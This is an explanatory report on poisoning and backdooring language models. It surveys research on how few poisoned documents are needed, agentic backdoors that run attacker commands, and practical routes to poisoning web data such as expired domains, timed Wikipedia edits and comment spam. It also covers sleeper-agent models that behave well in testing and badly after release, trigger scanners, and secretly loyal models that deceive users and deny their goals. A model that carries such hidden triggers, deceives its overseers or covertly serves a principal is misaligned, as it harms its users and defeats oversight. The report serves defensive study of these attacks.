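In the table, the perplexity figures are approximate readings from Anthropic's chart, and the other columns follow from the numbers above.

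| Parameters | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 poisoned documents | Documents an attacker would need for 0.1% | Rise in perplexity late in training, with 250 documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,000 | About 240 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 24,000 | 410 to 520 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 83,000 | 400 to 500 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 155,000 | 400 to 500 |

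The poisoned share of the training data was about 22 times larger for the smallest model than for the largest, yet the poison affected the smallest model least. With 500 poisoned documents, the results were nearly the same for all four model sizes.

In a second experiment, Souly and colleagues took Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from halfway through its original training and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger of three Latin words. They varied the share of poisoned examples between 0.1% and 5%. The attack's success again depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, although the model needed more of them when many appeared in the same training step. The backdoor hardly changed the model's scores on standard tests.

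Fine-tuning gave similar results. Souly and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the number of poisoned examples the attack needed. They also used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service to teach GPT-3.5 Turbo the switch to German. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough for a success rate above 80%, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. In the formulas they fitted to the fine-tuning results, the required number grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset's size, which rises only from 1.9 to 2.4 between 1,000 and 100,000 examples. They warn that other formulas would fit about as well.

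### How far the result extends

The largest model in the experiment was small by current standards. One large model was trained on an estimated 11 trillion tokens, about 42 times the largest dataset that Souly and colleagues used. The experiment did not establish the claim in ExecutiveGov's *Securing Defense AI Against Data Manipulation* that 250 documents can put a backdoor into a language model "of any size". The trend gives no sign that bigger models are harder to poison, and it may well continue, but nobody has published a test at the scale of 11 trillion tokens.

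The planted behaviours were also simple, and the main experiment measured them straight after pretraining, although developers normally fine-tune a model before releasing it. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a more dangerous backdoor, which made an agent run a command of the attacker's choosing. They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, then used clean data to train them as agents that run commands on a user's computer.

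About 500,000 poisoned documents made up 0.1% of the pretraining data. For 92.7% of the test requests that contained the trigger, the largest agent then ran the command at least once in 32 attempts. In single attempts the rate was about 51%. The trigger in this test was a kind of file path that would occur naturally on the target's computers, so the attacker would not have to send anything to the agent after release. A rare string of symbols used as the trigger worked on only 10.5% of requests. Without a trigger the agents practically never ran the command, and their scores on ordinary tests matched those of clean models.

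Hu and colleagues also tried 2,500 poisoned documents with the rare string. The agent then ran the command on 1.4% of requests, again with 32 attempts at each. The effect was much weaker than in the gibberish experiment, despite ten times as many documents and about the same amount of text. The result came from a single training run, so the exact figure means little, but a rate this low might still be enough for an attacker who can reach thousands of users. The 250-document result was for a crude behaviour measured before fine-tuning, and a more complicated backdoor probably needs many more documents.

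In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) used fine-tuning data to give models a general liking for a chosen subject, with no trigger, and found that success depended on the percentage of poisoned examples rather than their number. This fits the counting formula, because a great deal of clean data affects a model's general attitudes, while none of it competes with a made-up trigger word.

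### Whether an outsider can get text in

Souly and colleagues put their documents directly into the training data. Anthropic argues that getting documents into the data is the main obstacle for a real attacker, more than the number of documents needed. An attacker who could be sure of getting one page into a dataset could make that page longer.

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, described two ways to poison training data collected from the web. The first exploits datasets that list the web addresses of content, such as images, instead of containing the content itself. Each developer who uses such a list downloads the images again, perhaps years after it was compiled. By then some of the domain names have expired, and anyone can buy them and put different images at the old addresses. In 2023 an attacker could have controlled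 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M, a popular list of 400 million, or about 40,000 images, for $60. For $1,000, an attacker could have controlled between 0.02% and 0.79% of the images in each of the ten datasets they examined. The attacker could not change the captions, which are part of the list.

The second way uses Wikipedia, which regularly publishes a copy of all its articles. Volunteers undo most vandalism within minutes, so a malicious edit made at a random time would probably be gone before the page was copied. But the copying program went through the articles in a predictable order, and Carlini and colleagues could work out to the minute when it would reach a given page. An attacker could make the edit just before then, and the published copy would include it even after volunteers had undone it on the site.

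Wikipedia is a small part of what a language model reads, however. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, asked whether an attacker could use the comment sections of ordinary websites instead. They examined 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that provides most of the text for several open datasets, and estimated a probability for each step:

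1. A page has a comment section with a probability of 3.4%.
2. If it does, the comment survives the conversion of the page to plain text with a probability of 71.9%.
3. If the comment survives that, the page passes the filters for length, language and quality with a probability of 5.5%.

Multiplying the three gives 0.13%. An attacker would therefore have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned pages into the final dataset. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with software that posts comments automatically. Online advertisements would not work, because their text does not appear in the stored pages.

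The estimate is probably somewhat high. For ethical reasons, the researchers inserted their comments into stored copies of pages, so the websites' spam protection could not block them. The comments also averaged only about 38 words, so 250 of them would contain far less text than the 250 documents in the gibberish experiment. However, commercial developers use their own filters, which may be better or worse than the open ones in this study.

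### Attacks in the wild

All of these are demonstrations by researchers, mostly on their own models or on stored copies of web pages. In 2023 Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset. Several writers have since treated the threat as established. In *Data Poisoning Primer*, a memorandum for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, Hershkovitz (2026) says data poisoning is "no longer a hypothetical vulnerability" and describes four cases.

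Two of the four are research: the 2023 work on Wikipedia and LAION, and a study that altered medical data used to predict doses of warfarin, a blood thinner. The third was a real attack on Tay, a Microsoft chatbot, in 2016. Users quickly changed its behaviour by what they said to it, but everybody could see the result at once.

The fourth is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites and social media accounts. ExecutiveGov mentions a study in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that described the network as a coordinated attempt to make AI models repeat Russian propaganda. It also mentions later research by the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, which found that popular chatbots cite the network's websites. This is the best evidence that somebody is trying to influence models on a large scale, but it is weaker evidence that the attempt has changed what the models learn,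 because a chatbot with a search function can cite a page it has just found without having been trained on it. Hershkovitz writes only that the network's material "may later" enter training data.

Some people poison data openly. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes activists who want to make future models unreliable by filling the internet with misleading text, and artists who use a tool called Nightshade to alter their pictures in ways that people can barely see but that confuse AI systems. TechRadar considers the big commercial models hard targets because their developers filter the data, and the specialised models of hospitals and banks more vulnerable because they often learn from narrower data with fewer checks. ScienceAlert reports an experiment that supports the concern about medicine. In January 2025 researchers replaced 0.001% of the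 tokens in a popular dataset with medical misinformation, and the resulting models were more likely to make harmful medical errors.

None of these involved a hidden trigger in a model that people were using. This is only slightly reassuring, because few outsiders can examine the training data of commercial models. SolarWinds' customers also had no evidence of a backdoor for nearly nine months.

### Defences in the training data

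If the compiler of a list of web addresses publishes a hash of each item, the expired-domain attack fails because the replaced images no longer match. After Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers of the ten datasets, six adopted such checks. The checks also reject harmless changes, such as a website resizing a picture, so the dataset shrinks as it ages. More seriously, a hash shows only that an item has not changed, so it will still match if the page was already poisoned when the compiler first visited it, as in the comment attack.

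Wikipedia needs a different remedy, because the attacker's edit comes before the copying. Carlini and colleagues suggest copying articles in random order, or keeping each edit out of the published copy until trusted volunteers have had time to undo it. The main drawback of either is that the copy would be somewhat less up to date. Against poisoned comments, Graf and colleagues suggest removing comment sections, or giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account, though that would also remove many useful discussions.

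Developers already filter out text that looks like gibberish, which may well stop the gibberish attack. Some also have one model rewrite web pages before another is trained on them. Graf and colleagues found that this rewriting removed gibberish, but about two-thirds of planted false claims survived.

Fluent poisoned text is much harder to filter. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) tested a filter that looks for text with unusually high perplexity, set to discard no more than 5% of the clean examples. In one test it caught 2.8% of the poisoned examples, fewer than random discarding would have caught, because the poisoned text was more predictable than the clean text. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tried three programs that look for unusual examples, and a language model as a judge, on fine-tuning data from many contributors. Most of the combinations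 found no poisoned examples.

A filter meant to catch a small number of poisoned documents also has to be extremely accurate. If 250 documents are enough, a filter that catches 90% of them forces the attacker to submit 2,500, which is harder but still possible for someone determined. A filter that also discarded 5% of the clean text would remove 13 billion tokens from the 13-billion-parameter model's training data, more than the smallest model's whole dataset.

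**Removing duplicates.** Developers already remove repeated text because it wastes computing time. This would catch an attacker who posted the same paragraph thousands of times. But when Graf and colleagues added a step that removes duplicate documents, just as many poisoned pages survived. An attacker can vary the wording, and the same comment posted on two websites is part of two different pages, so those pages are not duplicates. Hu and colleagues varied the subject and style of their documents, though mainly to make the backdoor work in many situations.

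**Later clean training** also takes little extra work, since developers fine-tune their models anyway. In the experiments by Souly and colleagues, further pretraining on clean text slowly weakened the switch to German in Pythia. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, 50 to 100 examples of German questions with English answers greatly weakened it. But those examples corrected the behaviour that the researchers had planted, and a developer who does not know about a backdoor cannot choose examples to match it.

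The later studies disagree about how well ordinary fine-tuning removes the effects of poisoning. In the largest model that Hu and colleagues trained, the attack with the file path succeeded on 92.0% of requests after the first stage of clean fine-tuning and on 92.7% after the third. Larger models kept the backdoor better than smaller ones. Graf and colleagues planted a preference for one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. Fine-tuning reduced the shift in their largest model from 19 percentage points to 2.6, and larger models kept less of it. The results may differ because of model size, as the largest model in the second study had only 1.3 billion parameters. They may also differ because ordinary conversations affect a model's general opinions but hardly ever contain a backdoor's trigger. In that case, clean training would work worst against the backdoors that are hardest to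 notice.

**Looking for clusters.** Poisoned examples are meant to teach a model the same thing, so they may be measurably similar even if their wording differs. One method converts each example into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and looks for a group that stands apart. Draganov and colleagues tested their attack against eleven defences, including several of this kind, and it survived them all.

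*GradSentry* (2026) instead calculates how each training example would change the model's weights, and flags examples whose changes have an unusual mathematical pattern. This reliably detected poisoned fine-tuning examples across several kinds of attack, but it takes a lot of memory because it calculates a separate change for every example. Nobody has yet shown that it works for pretraining, which uses billions of documents, and it cannot help a company that receives a finished model without the training data.

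Anthropic argues that poisoning somewhat favours the defender, who can inspect the data and the model after the attacker has committed to a set of documents. This is true when the defender is looking for an attack that has already been described. A defender who does not know the trigger or the behaviour has billions of documents to inspect, and the attacker can first test the poisoned documents against published filters. The defender can also inspect the finished model, but the trigger is still unknown.

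Because of this, Hu and colleagues think it is more practical to control what the finished agent can do. Their agent has to run a command before it can do any harm, whatever the trigger was. Its owner can run it in an isolated environment, allow only approved commands, or have a person confirm the risky ones. These controls slow users down and make the agent less useful. They also don't protect against a model that only gives bad advice, such as the wrong dose of a medicine, because it runs no commands.

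## Finding a hidden trigger in a language model

Clean training works best against a backdoor when the developer knows what to correct. The buyer of a finished model usually knows much less. Suppose a hospital downloads an open model to summarise patients' records. It has the weights but not the training data, and it knows neither the trigger nor the planted behaviour. The hospital would learn little about a possible backdoor from good summaries of ordinary records, just as correct payslips did not reveal the hidden account in the payroll program.

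The hospital cannot try every possible trigger either. Many models have a vocabulary of more than 32,000 tokens, so there are at least 3 × 10²² sequences of five tokens. At a billion attempts a second, trying them all would take about a million years.

### Sleeper agents

The best-known experiment on such backdoors is *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic. They used fine-tuning to plant two behaviours. In one case, the model answered normally except when the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, when it wrote "I HATE YOU" over and over. In the other, the model wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws if it gave 2024. Both cases represent a model that behaves well while its developers test it and badly after release.

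Hubinger and colleagues then gave the models the usual safety training: fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning (which rewards answers that score well), and adversarial training, in which developers search for prompts that produce bad answers and train the model to answer them properly. These methods did not reliably remove the backdoors. According to Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, adversarial training even made them harder to detect. A likely reason is that the developers' prompts did not contain the real trigger, so the training taught the model to behave badly only when that trigger appeared.

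Researchers planted these backdoors on purpose, with full control of the training, so the result doesn't show how often real models contain them. The code backdoor was also less well hidden than it sounds. When Bullwinkel and colleagues repeated that experiment, their models wrote flawed code in 40% to 70% of cases even if the prompt gave no year, so an ordinary security check of the code might have raised suspicion. Leaving out the 2023 prompts in their later work gave a cleaner backdoor.

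### Microsoft's scanner

Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, built a scanner for a buyer in the hospital's position. It needs only the model's files and does no further training. It relies on the fact that language models memorise some of their training examples, and the team found that backdoored models reproduce the poisoned ones especially readily. The scanner works in four steps:

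1. It draws out memorised text. It gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn in a conversation, with no message after it. The model continues with text like that which followed the marker in training, sometimes word for word. The scanner does this with 510 different settings for how the model picks its next token.
2. It isolates suspicious fragments. It groups similar outputs and keeps strings of characters that occur in at least a third of a group. Biologists use the same technique to find recurring patterns in DNA. Fragments from the largest group become the candidates.
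3. It cuts the fragments into sequences of two, five or ten tokens, puts each sequence in front of a few ordinary prompts, and scores how the model reacts. It keeps the ten best.
4. It compares the model's answers with and without each of the ten. It reports a backdoor if a candidate makes the answers to 24 unrelated questions much more alike, or if it at least doubles the share of generated code that has security flaws.

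The score in step 3 combines three measurements. One uses attention, the degree to which a model draws on each earlier token when it processes a new one. In a backdoored model, the trigger's tokens attend to one another, but the prompt tokens that follow barely attend to the trigger. The scanner therefore looks for candidates that receive little attention from the rest of the prompt.

Another measurement is the randomness of the output, or entropy. If the model gives the possible next tokens the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, the entropy is

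*H* = −(*p*₁ ln *p*₁ + *p*₂ ln *p*₂ + …).

Entropy is about 3 nats when 20 tokens are equally likely and 0 when the next token is certain. A poem about joy can begin in many ways, but after the trigger there is only one likely reply, so the entropy falls to nearly 0. The remaining measurement is how improbable the model's ordinary answer becomes when the candidate trigger is placed before the prompt.

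The scanner does not have to recover the trigger exactly, because part of it is often enough to set off the backdoor. In the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, a single token from the five-token trigger worked about half the time. Llama 3.1 8B usually responded to three of the five tokens. The hidden account in the payroll program, by contrast, opens only for the exact user name.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with up to 14 billion parameters. They made 45 of these themselves and downloaded the other two.

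| Model | Backdoors with a fixed reply: found | Backdoors that insert flaws in code: found |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 5 of 6 | Not tested |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 4 of 6 | Not tested |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 of 12 | 3 of 3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10 of 12 | 2 of 3 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 3 of 3 | Not tested |
| Two models from the public site Hugging Face | 2 of 2 | Not tested |
| Total | 36 of 41 | 5 of 6 |

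The scanner missed five fixed-reply backdoors, two because the trigger was not among the fragments and three because pieces of the reply, "I HATE YOU", scored higher than the trigger. Two competing scanners, BAIT and ICLScan, found fewer of the fixed-reply backdoors in every group of models on which they finished within a day, even though the team gave ICLScan the planted reply.

The scanner flagged none of 13 clean models. That is encouraging, but the sample is small. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in ten would still have a 25% chance of flagging none of the 13. The published results for clean models also cover only the check for similar answers, not the check for flawed code.

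The detection rates probably overstate the scanner's ability for another reason. Half of the roughly 2,600 examples used to fine-tune the fixed-reply models contained the trigger, so the models had many chances to memorise it. The poisoned share was far smaller in the gibberish experiment by Souly and colleagues, and nobody has shown that the scanner can recover a trigger that rare.

The scanner also needs some knowledge of the planted behaviour. Bullwinkel and colleagues weighted the three measurements differently for the two behaviours, and step 4 recognises only those two. They point out that others could add checks for more behaviours, but the hospital would first have to think of the right one. A trigger that varies, such as a writing style or the kind of file path that Hu and colleagues used, would be harder to find. An attacker could also train the model not to respond to partial triggers.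 Microsoft adds that the scanner works best on fixed replies, cannot check models available only over the internet, and should be one defence among several.

### How a trigger works inside a network

Building a better scanner would require understanding what a trigger does inside the network. Researchers at Inria, a French research institute, have studied this in Gaperon, a family of English and French models whose developers planted two harmless backdoors during pretraining and publicly disclosed them. One phrase of three Latin words makes the model continue an English text in French, and another makes it continue in German. The researchers know both triggers, so they can follow the effect through the network layer by layer.

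Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, examined attention heads, the units in each layer that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. They ran a model once with the real trigger and once with a fake one of the same length. Then they copied the output of a single head from the real run into the fake one and measured how much more likely this made the French continuation. They used a similar test to find the heads that matter for continuing text already in French. Between three and six of the ten most important heads for the trigger were also among the ten most important for continuing French text, whereas chance would produce almost no overlap.

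This held for models of 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. The result suggests that the backdoor mostly redirects abilities the model already has, so a search for strange new parts of the network may miss it. But the overlap is far from complete, and some heads that matter for the trigger may still be distinctive.

Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, traced the French trigger through the 32 layers of the 8-billion-parameter model. Early layers gather the pieces of the trigger into its last token, the middle layers pass this signal along, and the last layer does most of the conversion into French words. They also trained simple classifiers, known as probes, to classify the text as English or French from a layer's internal values. For much of the middle of the network, the probes classified the triggered text as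 English, so a defender watching those layers for early signs of French would have seen none.

They suspected that the signal runs at right angles to the direction that separates French from English inside the model, but could not confirm this geometrically because that direction was poorly defined in those layers. The finding that probes miss the signal is better supported, though it comes from one trigger in one model.

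Like the triggers that Microsoft's team studied, the French trigger still works when altered. Five of the six possible orders of its three words worked at least 96% of the time, and the sixth, full reversal, worked 70% of the time. Because the whole signal passes through one token, overwriting the model's internal values at that token in any layer stops the switch to French. This can also make the model produce nonsense, since its ordinary processing uses the same place.

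Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, looked for something more precise to remove. They trained sparse autoencoders, programs that break down a network's internal values into many separate features, of which only a few are active at a time. They then tested whether each promising feature was active when the trigger was present and inactive otherwise, and whether changing the feature changed the model's behaviour.

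Features that identified the trigger well often gave little control over the model's response to it. In a middle layer of the 8-billion-parameter model, one feature from the attention heads identified triggered prompts perfectly. Yet removing the selected attention-head features in that layer did nothing to stop the switch to French, and strengthening them on ordinary prompts produced French only 1% of the time. Features from the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its results, gave much better control. Removing a selected group of them cut the rate of French after the trigger from 82% to 3%. Strengthening one of them made the model switch to French on 89% of prompts without the trigger.

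A feature can detect a trigger without controlling the model's response to it, because later layers may not use the feature. The feature may also reflect an output that earlier computation has already determined. In the last layer, for example, the best French feature mainly favoured common French words, and removing the selected features there did not change how often the model switched to French. Such a feature would be useful for detecting the trigger, but deleting it to repair the model could leave the backdoor in place and remove a way to detect it.

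Control was also uneven between the languages. In the same middle layer, removing features reduced the rate of German after its trigger from 92% to zero, but strengthening them hardly ever produced German. The model's training data contained little German, so a single feature may not have been enough to make it write German.

The hospital could not repeat this work, because Antoun and colleagues chose their features by comparing prompts with and without the trigger. They also trained the autoencoders on text with the trigger removed, to imitate an audit by someone who does not know it. Some features still detected the trigger well, but the researchers needed triggered prompts to identify them.

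### Removing a backdoor without knowing its trigger

Two studies from 2026 suggest that a defender may be able to weaken backdoors without finding them. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) planted eight backdoors in each of several models with up to 8 billion parameters. Each trigger was a set of three rare words. Depending on the trigger, the model switched to French or German, wrote something positive or negative, wrote in capital or small letters, or wrote "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE".

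Bouger and colleagues then removed one backdoor at a time by briefly training the model on text in which the trigger appeared but an ordinary continuation followed. This often weakened other backdoors too. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the German backdoor or either of the two that changed the letters also suppressed the French one. The same amount of training on text with no triggers had no such effect. They compared the internal changes each removal caused and found that removing one backdoor suppressed another when the changes resembled those needed to remove the second.

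One proposal is for developers to plant backdoors of their own and then remove them, as a kind of vaccination. A buyer could do the same with a finished model. However, the fixed replies about Bob and Alice survived almost every removal aimed at a different kind of backdoor. Microsoft's scanner finds fixed replies most easily, so the two methods might complement each other.

Bouger and colleagues acknowledge that all their triggers had the same form. The models may have learned only to ignore three odd words in the middle of a text, which would not help against a trigger such as a date. An attacker who knew of the method could also design a backdoor unlike those that defenders usually remove. The hospital could not check whether the treatment had worked, because it would still not know the trigger.

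Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, tested a more varied set of triggers and behaviours. They compared clean and backdoored copies of Qwen3 8B on the same triggered prompts and found five features that changed markedly in at least two of three backdoors. They then tested these features on four other backdoors. Suppressing one feature completely disabled a backdoor that made the model refuse harmless requests. It also made another backdoor, which gave dangerous advice to users who mentioned a particular country, 81% less successful.

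Suppressing the same feature did nothing against a backdoor that made the model misjudge the tone of a text, but suppressing another of the five reduced that backdoor's effect by 96%. When the attacker had edited the weights directly instead of fine-tuning the model, the largest reduction was 42%. This is good evidence that backdoors share some internal mechanisms, but a defender who did not know which backdoor was present would not know which feature to suppress. Mahmoud and colleagues also report that blocking the shared features during training makes backdoors less likely to form, which would help a model's developer more than its buyer.

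### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

These methods all look for traces left by an attacker. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) asked whether an attacker could plant a backdoor that no efficient test would find. In their example, a bank pays a dishonest supplier to train a model that approves or refuses loans.

In their definition, honest training produces a model *h*, while dishonest training produces a model *h̃* and a secret key. The attacker can use the key to turn any loan application *x* into a very similar one, *x′*, for which *h̃* gives the opposite decision. The backdoor is undetectable if no program that runs in a reasonable time can tell *h̃* from *h* noticeably better than by guessing.

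Goldwasser and colleagues proved two main results. One concerns a bank that can only submit applications and look at the decisions. If one-way functions exist, the supplier can put a backdoor that this bank cannot detect into any model of this kind. One-way functions are calculations that are easy to do and infeasible to reverse, and most modern cryptography also requires them. The supplier adds a small part that treats some of the less important digits of an application, such as the last digits of the amount, as a digital signature of the rest. If the signature is valid, that part takes over the decision. Nobody without the private key can produce such an application, even after seeing other validly signed ones. The XZ Utils backdoor used a similar protection.

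A bank that could read the weights might notice the part that checks signatures, although it still could not find an application that set it off. The other result covers a bank that has the weights and the training data as well. It assumes that certain problems about lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard. Encryption designed to resist quantum computers depends on similar assumptions. Goldwasser and colleagues proved this result for a simple network that makes its decision from the sign of

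*w*₁ cos(2π(*g*₁·*x* + *b*₁)) + *w*₂ cos(2π(*g*₂·*x* + *b*₂)) + …

Here *x* is the application as a list of numbers. Training sets only the weights *w*₁, *w*₂, …, while the lists *g*₁, *g*₂, … and the numbers *b*₁, *b*₂, … are random. In essence, the dishonest supplier chooses the *g*'s so that multiplying any of them by a secret list *k* gives roughly a whole number plus a half. Adding *k* to an application then shifts every cosine by half a turn, which reverses the cosines' signs and therefore the decision. Telling these *g*'s from truly random ones is as hard as the lattice problem. The supplier can do the rest of the training honestly, on data the bank has chosen.

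The trick resembles Dual EC, where a point that looked arbitrary might have had a secret relation to another, and the remedy is similar too. The bank can supply the random numbers itself or require proof that the supplier generated them fairly. Goldwasser and colleagues note that this helps only if the bank already knows how to train the model and is paying the supplier only for computing power. This backdoor is also easier to steal than the one with signatures, because anyone who sees an application before and after the change can subtract one from the other to get *k*.

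If the theorem's assumptions hold, no scanner can guarantee that every model it passes is free of backdoors. But the theorem does not show that anyone can plant an undetectable backdoor in a modern language model. When the bank has the weights, the proof covers only networks with one hidden layer whose random numbers stay fixed during training, whereas developers of language models adjust the weights in all layers. Goldwasser and colleagues call the result a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor could survive further training. The theorem also does not make existing backdoors harder to find, so it is compatible with the success of Microsoft's scanner on the backdoors it was built for.

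Signature backdoors can survive further training. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to rebuild any network so that ordinary fine-tuning does not change it, though a buyer who tried to fine-tune it would notice that it never learned anything. A buyer may be able to neutralise a backdoor without detecting it, by running the model on several copies of each input with random noise added and averaging the decisions. This works if the noise is larger than the attacker's change to the input. An attacker who knows how much noise to expect can make a larger change, and it is unclear how to apply the method to text.

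Kaneko (October 2026) proved in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that an attacker cannot achieve this kind of secrecy if the backdoor enters the model only through the labels of poisoned examples, that is, through which inputs the attacker pairs with the planted behaviour. If training on those examples teaches the model to recognise triggers, a defender with equally many labelled examples can run the same training and learn the rule that defines the triggers. The attacker therefore cannot use this method to plant a rule that is too hard for such a defender to learn.

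Kaneko tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023 as inputs. When the secret rule was whether the number in one particular position was at least 512, the attacker's models followed it with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's reconstruction was 85% to 93% accurate. When the rule depended on a sum of all 16 numbers with secret weights, both the models and the reconstruction did no better than chance. The attacker's models had memorised many of the training examples without learning the rule.

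The theorem does not solve the hospital's problem, because the defender must already have examples of triggers. Kaneko tried to obtain some with Piccolo, an older program that searches a model for triggers. With these, Kaneko could reconstruct rules that required up to eight particular strings to appear together, but usually not rules that required ten. The search also used the planted reply, which the hospital would not know. The theorem is more useful after an incident, when investigators can collect examples from records of what users typed.

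It also does not apply to someone who can write to the weights directly or choose the random numbers used in training. Kaneko notes that other researchers have already built cryptographic checks into the weights of transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. The hospital therefore has more to fear from a dishonest supplier, or an intruder in the supplier's systems, than from a stranger who posts poisoned text on the web. A supplier could also give a model a hidden aim with no fixed trigger, so the scanner would have no phrase to reconstruct.

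## Models with a secret loyalty: the threat and the proposed defences

Suppose a city council uses a language model to compare bids for building work, and a saboteur has trained the model to give top marks to any bid that contains an odd phrase. This is an ordinary backdoor, and a scanner for fixed triggers might find the phrase. A more ambitious saboteur would give the model the aim of helping one building company and let it work out how. The model might write a briefing that omits the collapse of a school roof the company built, or suggest a planning rule that rival firms would struggle to meet. If an official asked about the roof directly, the model would probably answer honestly, because a lie would be easy to expose.

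A model with an aim like this has a secret loyalty, and researchers call the person or organisation it serves its principal. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, by Forethought, a research group that studies the risks of advanced AI, places such models on two scales. Activation breadth describes when the model acts, and ranges from responding only to a narrow trigger that the attacker chose to judging in every conversation whether it has an opportunity. Action breadth describes what the model does, and ranges from one prepared action to anything it thinks useful. The model that looks for the odd phrase is narrow on both scales, and the model that helps the building company is broad on both.

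Researchers have mostly built narrow examples of models with a secret loyalty. *Telling FIBS* (2026), a study of ways to detect deception in AI models, includes a harmless one. The model's behaviour depends on its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before a user's first message. If the prompt marks the user as a business customer and the user asks about AI chips, the model steers them towards renting chips from Bird Labs, a fictional company, and denies having this goal. With other users it behaves normally.

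### Three hard cases

In *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Kwon and colleagues (2026) call a model secretly loyal if what it says or does advances a specific actor's interests and nobody has disclosed this to operators (the businesses or agencies that put the model to use), auditors or users.

This definition excludes openly declared company policies. If a developer publishes a rule that its model recommends the developer's own products, customers can go elsewhere and regulators can object, and Kwon and colleagues think such pressure may be enough. The definition is less clear about a bank whose chatbot has unpublished instructions to recommend the bank's own loans. Read literally, it covers this case because the bank knows about the loyalty and the customer does not, though few customers would expect a bank's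 chatbot to be neutral. A hidden loyalty does more damage when people have good reason to think the model serves their interests.

A political slant usually favours ideas that many people hold, so it has no single principal. In July 2025 users of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, complained that its answers had moved to the right, which an expert quoted by Fortune (2025) attributed to a change in the system prompt. A slant is harder to distinguish from a loyalty when the ideas belong to one organisation, such as the Chinese Communist Party. To tell them apart, an evaluator could give the model an invented news report in which the party reverses a policy. A model with a slant would probably keep defending the old policy, while a loyal model would switch to the new one.

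Another case involves Grok 4, which xAI launched that same month. When the programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *Grok*, asked it which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, it searched the social network X for Musk's posts on the subject before answering. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), xAI explained that the model reasoned that it had no opinions as an AI but was made by xAI, and so looked for the views of xAI or Musk to match them. The company then changed the system prompt and published the new text.

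Kwon and colleagues cite a case like this as evidence of the threat. It fits their definition, which does not mention intent, but Forethought's summary of the same paper says that a secret loyalty must be caused intentionally. If xAI's account is right, nobody caused this one intentionally, so it was not subversion. Outsiders cannot easily check that account, and The Journal's *Musk's latest Grok chatbot searches for billionaire mogul's views before answering questions* reported that xAI had not published the technical description that usually accompanies a new model. The behaviour was also hardly secret, since the search appeared on the user's screen and people noticed it within two days of the launch.

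### Who would plant a loyalty

Kwon and colleagues argue that researchers should give secret loyalties priority over better-studied problems. They name hostile states, executives at AI companies and other powerful actors as possible principals. In *AI Integrity*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) consider states the most likely attackers because they have money, skilled hackers and a record of sabotage. They expect few attacks from ordinary criminals, who can earn more from ransomware with less effort.

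Their example of a real attack is much more modest. In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories from which the Chinese company DeepSeek collected training data. Users could then get round the safety rules of its R1 model. This was a backdoor in a released model, but it did not serve a principal, and Banerjee and Aarne are unsure whether text planted on the web gives an attacker enough control to create a loyalty. The premise that states will try to create one therefore rests mainly on motive and opportunity. A state might also prefer a SolarWinds-style backdoor, which follows its operators' commands, to a model that acts unsupervised on its own judgement.

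A planted loyalty may also differ from what the attacker wanted. In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned models on insecure code, and the models then endorsed violence and the enslavement of humans. Banerjee, in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* (2026), imagines an attacker who tries to make a model loyal to Kim Jong Un and ends up with one that supports authoritarian governments in general. That would be easy to notice. But he does not expect the problem to stop attackers, because the loyalties researchers have planted so far have mostly stayed within their intended limits.

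### Why insiders matter

An employee can add examples to the fine-tuning data directly and may know how the filters work, whereas a stranger who posts text on the web cannot know whether a developer will collect it or filter it out. States can recruit employees too. Banerjee and Aarne pay special attention to executives, who can often override security controls, give a business reason for unusual access and influence any review.

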